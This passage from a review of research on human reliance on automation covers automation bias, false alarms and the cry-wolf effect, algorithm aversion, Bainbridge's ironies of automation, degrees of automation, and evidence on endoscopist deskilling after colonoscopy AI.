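Manzey and colleagues had instructed and trained the students to check every diagnosis. That may not have been the best policy, because checking took time and the students were under time pressure.

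A rough calculation suggests that checking every diagnosis may have taken the students more time than it saved. The aid in the first experiment was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. Suppose that a wrong repair order wastes 90 seconds, 60 for the repair itself and the rest for finding the real fault. Checking every diagnosis would then save at most 90/19, or about 4.7 seconds, per fault, so a ten-second check would lose time overall. In a real capsule the loss would be far larger because the crew's air supply would be at stake, but nobody told the students how much weight to give the simulated crew's safety.

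For the most part, the students seem to have been sensible about which checks to skip. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but continued to open about 93.5% of those they needed. They also checked less where checking took the most work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students whose aid also carried out the repair skipped more steps than the other students did, mainly adjustments to the system.

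An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) also suggests that time matters. Their most automated aid waited a fixed interval before acting so that the operator could veto the action. People using it spent more time checking than people with a less automated aid, perhaps because skipping the check would not have saved time. Manzey and colleagues caution that practice effects make this result hard to interpret.

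Time pressure can change how useful advice is, as well as how hard it is to check. A later article with the same main title, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, reports that time pressure made decisions worse, and that an aid reduced this effect only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even then, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. Similarly, in Dzindolet's photograph experiments, misuse was more common than disuse when students saw the detector's answer first.

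The time that checking takes can excuse some of the students who left readings unopened, but not those who opened every reading and took nothing in, because they spent that time anyway. Under the rule in the second section, their checks took just as long, but their chance of exposing an error had fallen close to zero. A supervisor who counted their checks would have found nothing wrong. The process test can therefore pass an operator who opens the readings without taking them in, unless it also measures whether the operator understood them.

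### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

The model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* starts from the similarity between missing a silent failure and following wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute most cases of both to operators shifting their attention away from the raw evidence. For example, a plant operator with an aid that diagnoses faults might accept a wrong diagnosis because they paid too little attention to the instrument readings that contradict it.

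A reliable and consistent aid, an inclination to trust technology and a heavy load of other work each make an operator more likely to pay less attention to the readings behind a diagnosis. The operator may stop opening them or may open them with less thought, and in both cases she knows less about the state of the plant than she believes.

If the aid's diagnosis is right, the operator's inattention does no harm and saves her some effort. This starts the first feedback loop, learned carelessness, in which each uneventful use makes the next lapse in attention more likely. If the diagnosis is wrong, she may catch the mistake in time or discover it after ordering the wrong repair. This starts the second loop, in which seeing the aid fail lowers her trust and makes her check more carefully.

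Lee and See's model contains a similar loop between trust and reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey's model adds what happens to attention between the two, and predicts that operators can keep looking at information while taking in less of it. It explains less about the rare operator who notices the contradiction and follows the aid anyway.

The second AutoCAMS experiment also tested the feedback loops. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and half did not. In each half, some students then received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others received 20.

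The evidence for the second loop is fairly good. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Among students in the longer session, those who had seen one early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest. After the failure, their stated trust slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they did not check any less.

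The evidence for the first loop was weaker. Students' trust rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they did not clearly become more careless. If uneventful use makes people careless, students should have followed the wrong diagnosis more often after 20 correct ones than after five. Among those who had never seen a failure, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. The difference is not significant and is in the opposite direction from the one expected. Students also did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on.

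These experiments provide little support for the loop, which is the part of the model that best explains why a good operator might get worse over the years. They do not refute learned carelessness, however, because the longest run lasted two hours, while an operator at work may go months without seeing an aid fail, and groups of 22 are too small to detect a modest effect.

### What the remedies reveal about the causes

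If operators follow wrong advice because they share responsibility with the machine, making them accountable for the result should help. Mosier and colleagues tried this with their airline pilots and found no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. In this experiment, telling pilots they were accountable was not enough to produce the feeling or the checking.

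Adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce either kind of error when Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same simulated flight task. Students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the pairs should have missed about 0.6 of the six events.

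One reason may be that the second student also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Each student may also have left the monitoring to the other, or both may have left it to the machine. Whatever the reason, two people who rely on the same monitor do not provide two independent checks.

Skitka tested warnings in the same experiment. She told some students that they could verify the monitor's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and how omission and commission errors happen. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

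The word on the screen made no difference, perhaps because it appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike. Telling students that they must verify did not significantly reduce errors either. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) in the ordinary group. But they missed as many unannounced events as the other students did. When a system fails silently, there is no wrong instruction to remind people of the warning.

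Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is too pessimistic about reducing errors. Skitka's training did not eliminate errors in any group, but her explanation of the errors helped participants when the automation gave wrong instructions. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, experiencing an actual failure helped students more than the advance warning they had all received. None of the 22 students who met an early failure and then five correct diagnoses followed the final diagnosis, which was wrong.

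Experiencing a failure may protect operators only against that kind of failure, though. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the process better and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully, and they followed wrong ones just as readily. They seem to have learned that the alarm could fail, rather than that the whole aid needed watching. Trainers who want operators to question diagnoses should therefore include wrong diagnoses in the training.

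## Why do operators ignore or switch off systems that could help them?

Operators often ignore alarms because most of the alarms they hear are false, as happens even with a sensitive detector when the danger is rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a condition is present once an alarm has sounded. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of real cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless cases in which it sounds anyway. Then

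chance that an alarm is true = *h·b* / (*h·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a detector catches 99% of faults but also sounds an alarm in 5% of the cases without one. In 100,000 cases, it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and sound 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 cases. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are true, so an operator who answers every alarm will find nothing wrong about 50 times for each real fault.

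If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the harmless cases produce only about 100 alarms, and about 50% of all alarms are true. Catching all 100 real cases while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% would raise the share of true alarms only from 1.94% to 1.96%.

### The cry-wolf effect

Designers can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm then misses more real cases. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If the readings of the detector above follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for dangerous ones, lowering its false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the share of real cases it catches from 99% to 81%.

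| Threshold | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| High | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |

The low threshold catches 18 more real cases but produces about 4,900 more false alarms. In theory, that is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 270 false alarms, as it easily might in a cockpit or a chemical plant.

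But the calculation assumes that operators respond to every alarm at either setting. After enough false alarms, people tend to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If operators ignore more than about 18% of the alarms at the low setting, fewer than 81 real cases get a response, and the high setting would have been safer. Well over half of the alarms from some air traffic control systems may be false, according to an unpublished paper by Krois (1999) cited by Wickens and Colcombe.

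### Heeding an alarm and relying on its silence

An operator can comply with an alarm when it sounds and continue other work while it is silent. The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer calls the second response reliance, but "reliance on silence" is clearer because most researchers use "reliance" for both responses. Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

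Compliance should depend on how often an alarm is true, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence means that all is well. At the low threshold above, about 2% of alarms are true, but silence is wrong only once in about 95,000 cases, so a sensible operator would doubt the alarm and hardly worry while it was silent. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance on silence.

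In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 report published as an article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no aid, and another had a simulated aid that was always right. Two more groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

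As predicted, students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge themselves, and they caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. Their tracking suffered, but when the alarm sounded they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid.

As predicted, the false alarms reduced compliance. Students with an aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, while students without an aid took 0.91 seconds to respond to comparable failures. Although their aid caught every failure, they were also worse than the unaided students at telling failures from normal readings. The false alarms also affected behaviour when the aid was silent. These students had no reason to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded, yet they tracked the target less well than the perfect-aid group even in trials with no failure and no alarm. Dixon and colleagues conclude that compliance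 and reliance on silence are not entirely independent, and that false alarms do more harm than misses.

False alarms may lower trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses. Another possible explanation is that an alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials with this aid, so students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare to judge the next alarm, rather than because they doubted the silence. Dixon and colleagues consider this second explanation but could not rule it out. The groups were also small, with only seven or eight students in each analysis.

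In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made false alarms and misses equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw a red cue if the simulated aid predicted a 3 and a green cue if it did not. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right. Making the green cue less accurate did not reduce compliance with the red one. But students relied on the green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time and not when it was right only 75% of the time, even though the green cue was still right 90% of the time. Visibility alone can't explain this difference, because students could see both cues and all the errors. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, and so stop relying on an "all is well" signal as soon as they have any reason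 to doubt the system.

Wickens and Colcombe found much less harm from false alarms. Student pilots performed a steering task while an alert that was right about 75% of the time warned them of aircraft on a collision course. For twelve pilots, false alarms and misses were equally common. Another twelve had four false alarms for every miss. The second group steered more accurately and was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, but it responded about a second more slowly in some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect.

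However, about half of the aircraft in this experiment were on a collision course, so even the second group's alerts were true about 70% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to systems where conflicts are so rare that most alerts are false. Many of the alarms operators work with are of this kind.

### When is it reasonable to ignore an alarm?

Dzindolet and colleagues use the term "disuse" only when relying on the system would have increased the operator's gains or reduced the losses, so ignoring an alarm is not always disuse. By the expected-value test, an operator should respond to an alarm when the expected loss prevented by responding is greater than the loss from responding.

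If 2% of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile only when the loss from an ignored fault is more than about 51 times the cost of a response. Suppose each response costs $10 and each ignored fault costs $300. Answering all 5,094 alarms would cost $50,940 and prevent losses of $29,700, so ignoring them is cheaper. If an ignored fault costs $100,000, answering every alarm is worthwhile, even though 98% are false. In safety-critical work, a high false-alarm rate therefore often doesn't justify skipping a quick check, though it may justify not shutting down a plant immediately.

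Routinely ignoring alarms can also look reasonable until a disaster happens. Suppose that 98 of the 99 real faults cost $300 each and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,400, and the operator should have answered every alarm. But someone who has seen only the cheap faults cannot learn this from experience. After the disaster, an investigator will see that the operator ignored a true alarm, but the operator had also ignored thousands of false ones.

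Other evidence can make a particular alarm much more credible. Suppose a second gauge reads high in half of the real faults but in only 1% of the false alarms. If that gauge reads high when the alarm sounds, the chance that the alarm is true rises from 2% to about 50%. An operator who ignores the alarm without taking a moment to check the gauge misses that information.

Switching off an alarm needs a stronger justification than ignoring it, because the operator will get no further warning that might prompt them to reconsider if circumstances change. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had good reason to silence the depth alarm in port, but it was still silent when the ship reached shallow water. Accident investigators and hospitals face similar questions about floods of alarms and clinicians who override warnings.

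### Confidence in one's own skill and the effort of using an aid

Operators also reject systems that don't give false alarms. In the simulated pasteurisation plant, operators who trusted their own skill more than they trusted the controllers tended to work by hand. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students mostly rejected a detector that was better than they were, and cite a similar result from Moes and others (1999), in which 67% of students disregarded an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

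People can become more confident in their own judgment without becoming more skilled. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, paid some participants for forecasts within 20 points of the truth and others only for more accurate ones. The easier target made participants more confident in their own forecasts, but not in those of a more accurate statistical model, and made them less likely to bet on the model. Operators whose routine work is easy might similarly overestimate how well they would do without an aid.

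Dzindolet and colleagues also expect "cognitive overhead", the mental effort of using the automation, to affect its use. If a controller takes 60 seconds to set up and saves 20 seconds on each batch, an operator with two batches to run saves time by leaving it off. With thirty batches, leaving it off wastes nine minutes. A decision that is reasonable for a short run may therefore become disuse during a long one, especially if the operator decides by habit.

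### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Seeing a system err can make people reluctant to use it, even when it still performs better than they do. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion and tested it in five experiments with statistical forecasts. The participants were lay people, and the tasks involved no danger.

In the first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They predicted real students' percentile ranks among their classmates from information such as test scores and interviews. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw their results. Others saw a statistical model's results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten forecasts would depend on their own answers or on the model's.

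People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen its results, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested this. Seeing the human make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

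Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first experiment, its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants' own forecasts. If the students' ranks were spread evenly, answering "50" every time would have given an average error of about 25. People who expected a sophisticated model to be accurate had reason to be disappointed, and their own forecasts were only slightly worse. But the same pattern appeared when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where the model was off by about four places and the participants by more than eight. Disappointment can explain the loss of confidence, but it doesn't explain why people chose their own forecasts when the model's were more accurate.

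Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people may also prefer a machine's advice. Lay people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The experiments asked them to make estimates about a visual stimulus and to forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues note that researchers have cited an influential paper, apparently the one by Dietvorst and colleagues, as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Most people may prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's until they see the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues also found that this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's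 estimate and their own. Experienced professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Experienced operators have their own judgment to compare with the machine's, and have probably seen the machine make mistakes. Both sets of experiments suggest that they will tend to reject its advice. Yet operators often accept wrong advice, as they did in the simulated engine fires, perhaps because they see it before forming their own view. A single tendency for or against machines can't explain both results.

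*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to reconcile the research by combining 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50. If responses follow bell curves, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than one to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. These differences are moderate, so many people don't follow the pattern.

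The review's explanation fits the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues quite well. After seeing the model's errors, participants were about equally confident in it and in the human, and most of those who rated the two equally chose the human. The model apparently had to seem better than the human to be chosen. An operator who thinks his knowledge of an old plant makes him more reliable than its diagnostic software might reject the software's advice for the same reason.

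However, according to MIT Sloan's account of the review, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting, so the ratings may not match what participants believed. The preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. A second review, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a mild average aversion to AI among consumers (0.21 standard deviations), which varied with the task and with what researchers called the AI. Choosing a product recommendation involves none of the workload or responsibility of running a plant, so neither average can predict what a plant operator will do.

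### Better thresholds, graded alarms and adjustable advice

Raising the threshold is the most direct way to reduce false alarms, but the right setting depends on the base rate as well as on the consequences of misses and false alarms. If the condition in the opening example occurred in 1 in 100 cases during start-up, instead of 1 in 1,000, about 17% of alarms at the low threshold would be true instead of 2%. A designer could therefore set a lower threshold for start-up than for steady running.

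The designer also has to set the alarm's threshold based on how the operator and the alarm perform together. Dzindolet and colleagues cite Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that the most accurate setting for an aid alone is not necessarily the most accurate for the aid and operator together. Testing an alarm without an operator cannot show whether people will still respond to it after a month of false alarms.

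Adding a second detector can reduce false alarms while missing few real cases. If the alarm sounds only when two detectors like the one in the example agree, and their errors are independent, it will catch 98 of the 100 real cases and give about 250 false alarms, so about 28% of its alarms will be true. But if the same dirt or electrical fault affects both detectors, most of the benefit disappears.

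A graded alarm is meant to keep the sensitivity of a low threshold without treating every alert as an emergency. Suppose the detector gives a "warning" when a reading passes the high threshold and a "caution" when it passes only the low one. In 100,000 cases there will be about 181 warnings, of which 81 are true, and about 4,900 cautions, of which 18 are true. Operators then have good reason to respond to warnings at once. But only about one caution in 270 is true, so operators will probably learn to ignore cautions, including the 18 true ones. Grading works best if operators can respond to a caution with little effort, for example by looking at another gauge when they next have a moment.

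Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe cite one by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) in which graded alarms helped people respond to the alarmed task when their other work was difficult. In another, by St. John and Manes (2002), graded alarms made a visual search more accurate, but the participants had no other work to do. Wickens and Colcombe gave their student pilots an extra amber or spoken alert for uncertain cases, but this had no general benefit. In their first experiment, graded alerts made the pilots' steering slightly worse, and sped up responses when steering was easy but slowed them when it was hard.

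This was a hard test for graded alarms because the middle level gave the pilots almost no information. About half of the aircraft that triggered it were on a collision course, roughly the same proportion as in the whole experiment. The result shows that a badly placed middle level can add work without helping, but it leaves open whether graded alarms would help operators who face thousands of false alarms for every few real faults.

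False alarms are only one reason operators reject a system, and fixing them won't help when an operator rejects it after one mistake or because he trusts his own skill more. Hiding the system's errors might increase its use, but operators need to see those errors to calibrate their trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A plant could apply this by letting operators adjust an automatic controller within narrow limits. The adjustments might make the controller less accurate, so the limits should be tight enough that it still outperforms manual control.

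## How do automation design and lost practice make operators dependent?

Some operators who depend on automation could check it but don't, while others no longer have the knowledge or practice to check it well. Most experiments on missed failures and wrong advice, including the 1993 flight simulation and the AutoCAMS experiments, concern people who could have checked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains such errors in terms of what people attend to. This explanation is of little help when an operator studies the gauges closely but can't tell what they mean.

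The remedies differ as well, because an operator who has forgotten how to diagnose a fault needs practice, not a reminder to look.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that ordinary design habits leave operators unable to check the automation. The paper is about conventional automation, mainly in process plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they cannot automate, a practice Parasuraman and Riley later called "abuse". The operators then have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which operators used to maintain by doing the routine work that is now automated.

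Bainbridge argues that timing and fine control fade without use, so a skilled operator who has only monitored a plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting by hand, he makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An out-of-practice operator who sees the output swing may not know whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the adjustment. He also usually takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

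Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. In 1983, former manual operators monitored many of the automated plants. Bainbridge reports a concern that these plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic control doesn't have that time. Even a skilled one may fail because he doesn't know what happened in the last hour.

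Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, as Bainbridge argues from research on vigilance. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers may require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* apparently did every hour. If a computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, operators cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear whether to follow the computer or the operator when their decisions differ.

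Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impossible. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training should also cover general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they rarely have to step in. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. That looks like disuse, but running the process manually would also have kept the operators in practice.

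The paper bases its argument on earlier studies and does not measure how quickly any skill fades. It gives good reasons to expect skills to fade, but a plant manager could not use it to decide whether operators need to practise weekly or yearly.

### Stages and degrees of automation

Designers can choose how much of a job to automate. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, one system might draw attention to an abnormal reading, while others diagnose the patient, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. Researchers use "level" to mean how much of the work the automation does at each stage. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) illustrates this with an aid that helps pilots avoid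 collisions.

| | Helps the pilot assess the situation | Helps the pilot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Displays all nearby aircraft | Offers possible manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left |
| Higher level | Displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat | Chooses the manoeuvre and sometimes carries it out |

A higher level or a later stage means a higher degree of automation. The degree is only a ranking, and it cannot order every pair of systems. For example, an aid that picks out the one threatening aircraft works at an earlier stage but a higher level than one that offers several manoeuvres, so neither clearly has the higher degree.

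### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Wickens argues that a higher degree of automation helps more while it works but does more harm when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is his 2014 meta-analysis with Onnasch, Manzey and Li. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of conventional or simulated automation.

The experiments measured such different things that the researchers could not average the effect sizes. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means that the result rose with every increase in degree, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means that there was no consistent pattern.

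| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. The workload result just missed statistical significance, and in two experiments a higher degree of automation clearly raised workload. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The researchers also counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, so the awareness measure partly overlaps with the errors it is supposed to explain.

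The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this change, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Choosing actions themselves may help operators remember what the system is doing. However, the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both by Manzey's group, which is too little evidence for a general rule about how far designers should automate.

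Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly. They doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they consider complex systems different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. Their caution is reasonable, since most participants in the meta-analysis were students doing simplified tasks. A nuclear plant's designers can still treat the results as a reason to test what happens after a failure, but not as an estimate of how bad it will be.

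An experiment by Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok (2014) shows the trade-off more concretely. People at the University of Michigan moved a simulated robotic arm, based on one that astronauts use, while avoiding a table and a no-go zone. Some steered by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. They practiced for several hours and then completed six trials without a system fault. On the seventh, the system received wrong coordinates, the line led into the table, and the proximity warning failed too.

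According to Wickens, the autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy while it worked, but its users did worst when it failed. The guidance line improved on manual control, with little loss of performance in the failure trial. Its users still had to steer, which probably kept them looking at the arm. Nobody in the experiment had years of skill to lose, so the result is about attention and awareness. The same is true of the meta-analysis. Wickens lists manual flying as a skill that can fade, but presents no measurements of pilots' flying.

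More automation can be the better choice even when it makes failures much more expensive, if failures are rare enough. Suppose an autopilot saves $10 more than a guidance line on every job that goes well, but costs $5,000 more when it fails. The autopilot is the better choice if it fails less than about once in 500 jobs. If operators then lose their skill from lack of practice, and the extra cost of a failure doubles, the autopilot must fail less than about once in 1,000 jobs to remain the better choice. Making the autopilot more reliable also gives operators less practice in taking over, so a designer who treats the cost of a failure as fixed will overestimate the benefit of greater reliability.

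### Can transparency soften the fall?

Designers could reduce the harm from failures by automating less, but they would lose some of the benefit automation brings when it works normally. Wickens argues that they can avoid this choice by making the automation transparent, either by explaining what it is doing and why or by clearly displaying the raw data it is working from. Operators who understand the situation should cope better with a failure, even when the automation normally makes the decisions.

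The evidence comes from experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, with 48 participants who had experience of air traffic control. A simulated aid recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Its recommendations were correct until it gave one that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes in addition to the ordinary radar display, which shows aircraft from above.

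Without the side view, participants resolved far fewer conflicts when the aid first failed. Participants with the side view had a much smaller drop, performed slightly better in routine conditions, and answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

This is good evidence that people need the relevant data to check advice. It is weaker evidence that explaining the automation helps, because the side view showed where the aircraft were, not how the aid had reached its recommendation. Participants without the side view were trying to judge a climb without a picture of altitude. Wickens also says the full experiment remains to be done, since nobody tested the display's effect when a lower degree of automation failed.

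Transparency can also have drawbacks. Bainbridge pointed out that if operators have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Displays that make everything easy to grasp may also teach operators less about the plant, because people remember better what they have had to think about. A side view helps a controller who knows how to separate aircraft, but it would not restore that skill in one who had lost it.

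### Did endoscopists lose skill after AI arrived?

Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct evidence of how people perform without AI after working with a deployed system. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma (the adenoma detection rate) by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

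Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and had an average of about 28 years of experience.

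The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop was similar after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If the male and female endoscopists had each kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later patients. The five women did roughly a quarter of the examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of that shortfall. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which may partly be chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall back.

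A before-and-after comparison without a control group cannot separate the effect of the AI from other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take many more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all patients. A change in patients could also explain why the detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, lower than the endoscopists had achieved without it a few months earlier.

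Even if the AI caused the whole drop, the comparison cannot show that the endoscopists had lost a skill. They may have been able to recognise adenomas as well as before but searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using it. A drop within about three months, after decades of practice, also looks more like a change of habit than forgetting. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped distinguish a change of habit from a loss of skill.

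*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether any loss remains after the AI is removed. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not the polyp was an adenoma, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

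| Endoscopists | Before AI | AI on | AI off again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI use |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those endoscopists also did not find more polyps with the AI on, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced ones were still learning, and two years of learning could have hidden a loss.

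A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation because its endoscopists worked with and without AI over the same period. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises the results for 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In unaided examinations, endoscopists who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without AI generally harms unaided detection. But this study was not randomised either, and three more years of experience could again have offset some loss of skill.

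In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) writes that the evidence that relying on AI harms performance comes from single or design-limited studies, which cannot show how large or lasting the harm is. That criticism seems to apply to the Polish result. A stronger study would randomly assign AI to some centres and compare unaided detection in all of them over the same months. Testing the same endoscopists on recorded examinations, with no other tasks to do, would then show whether they could still recognise what they had missed.

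Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Regular unaided work is the obvious candidate, but the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their diagnostic examinations without AI after it was introduced. If their skills really declined, lack of practice was probably not the cause, and a short manual period in each shift might not have prevented the decline.

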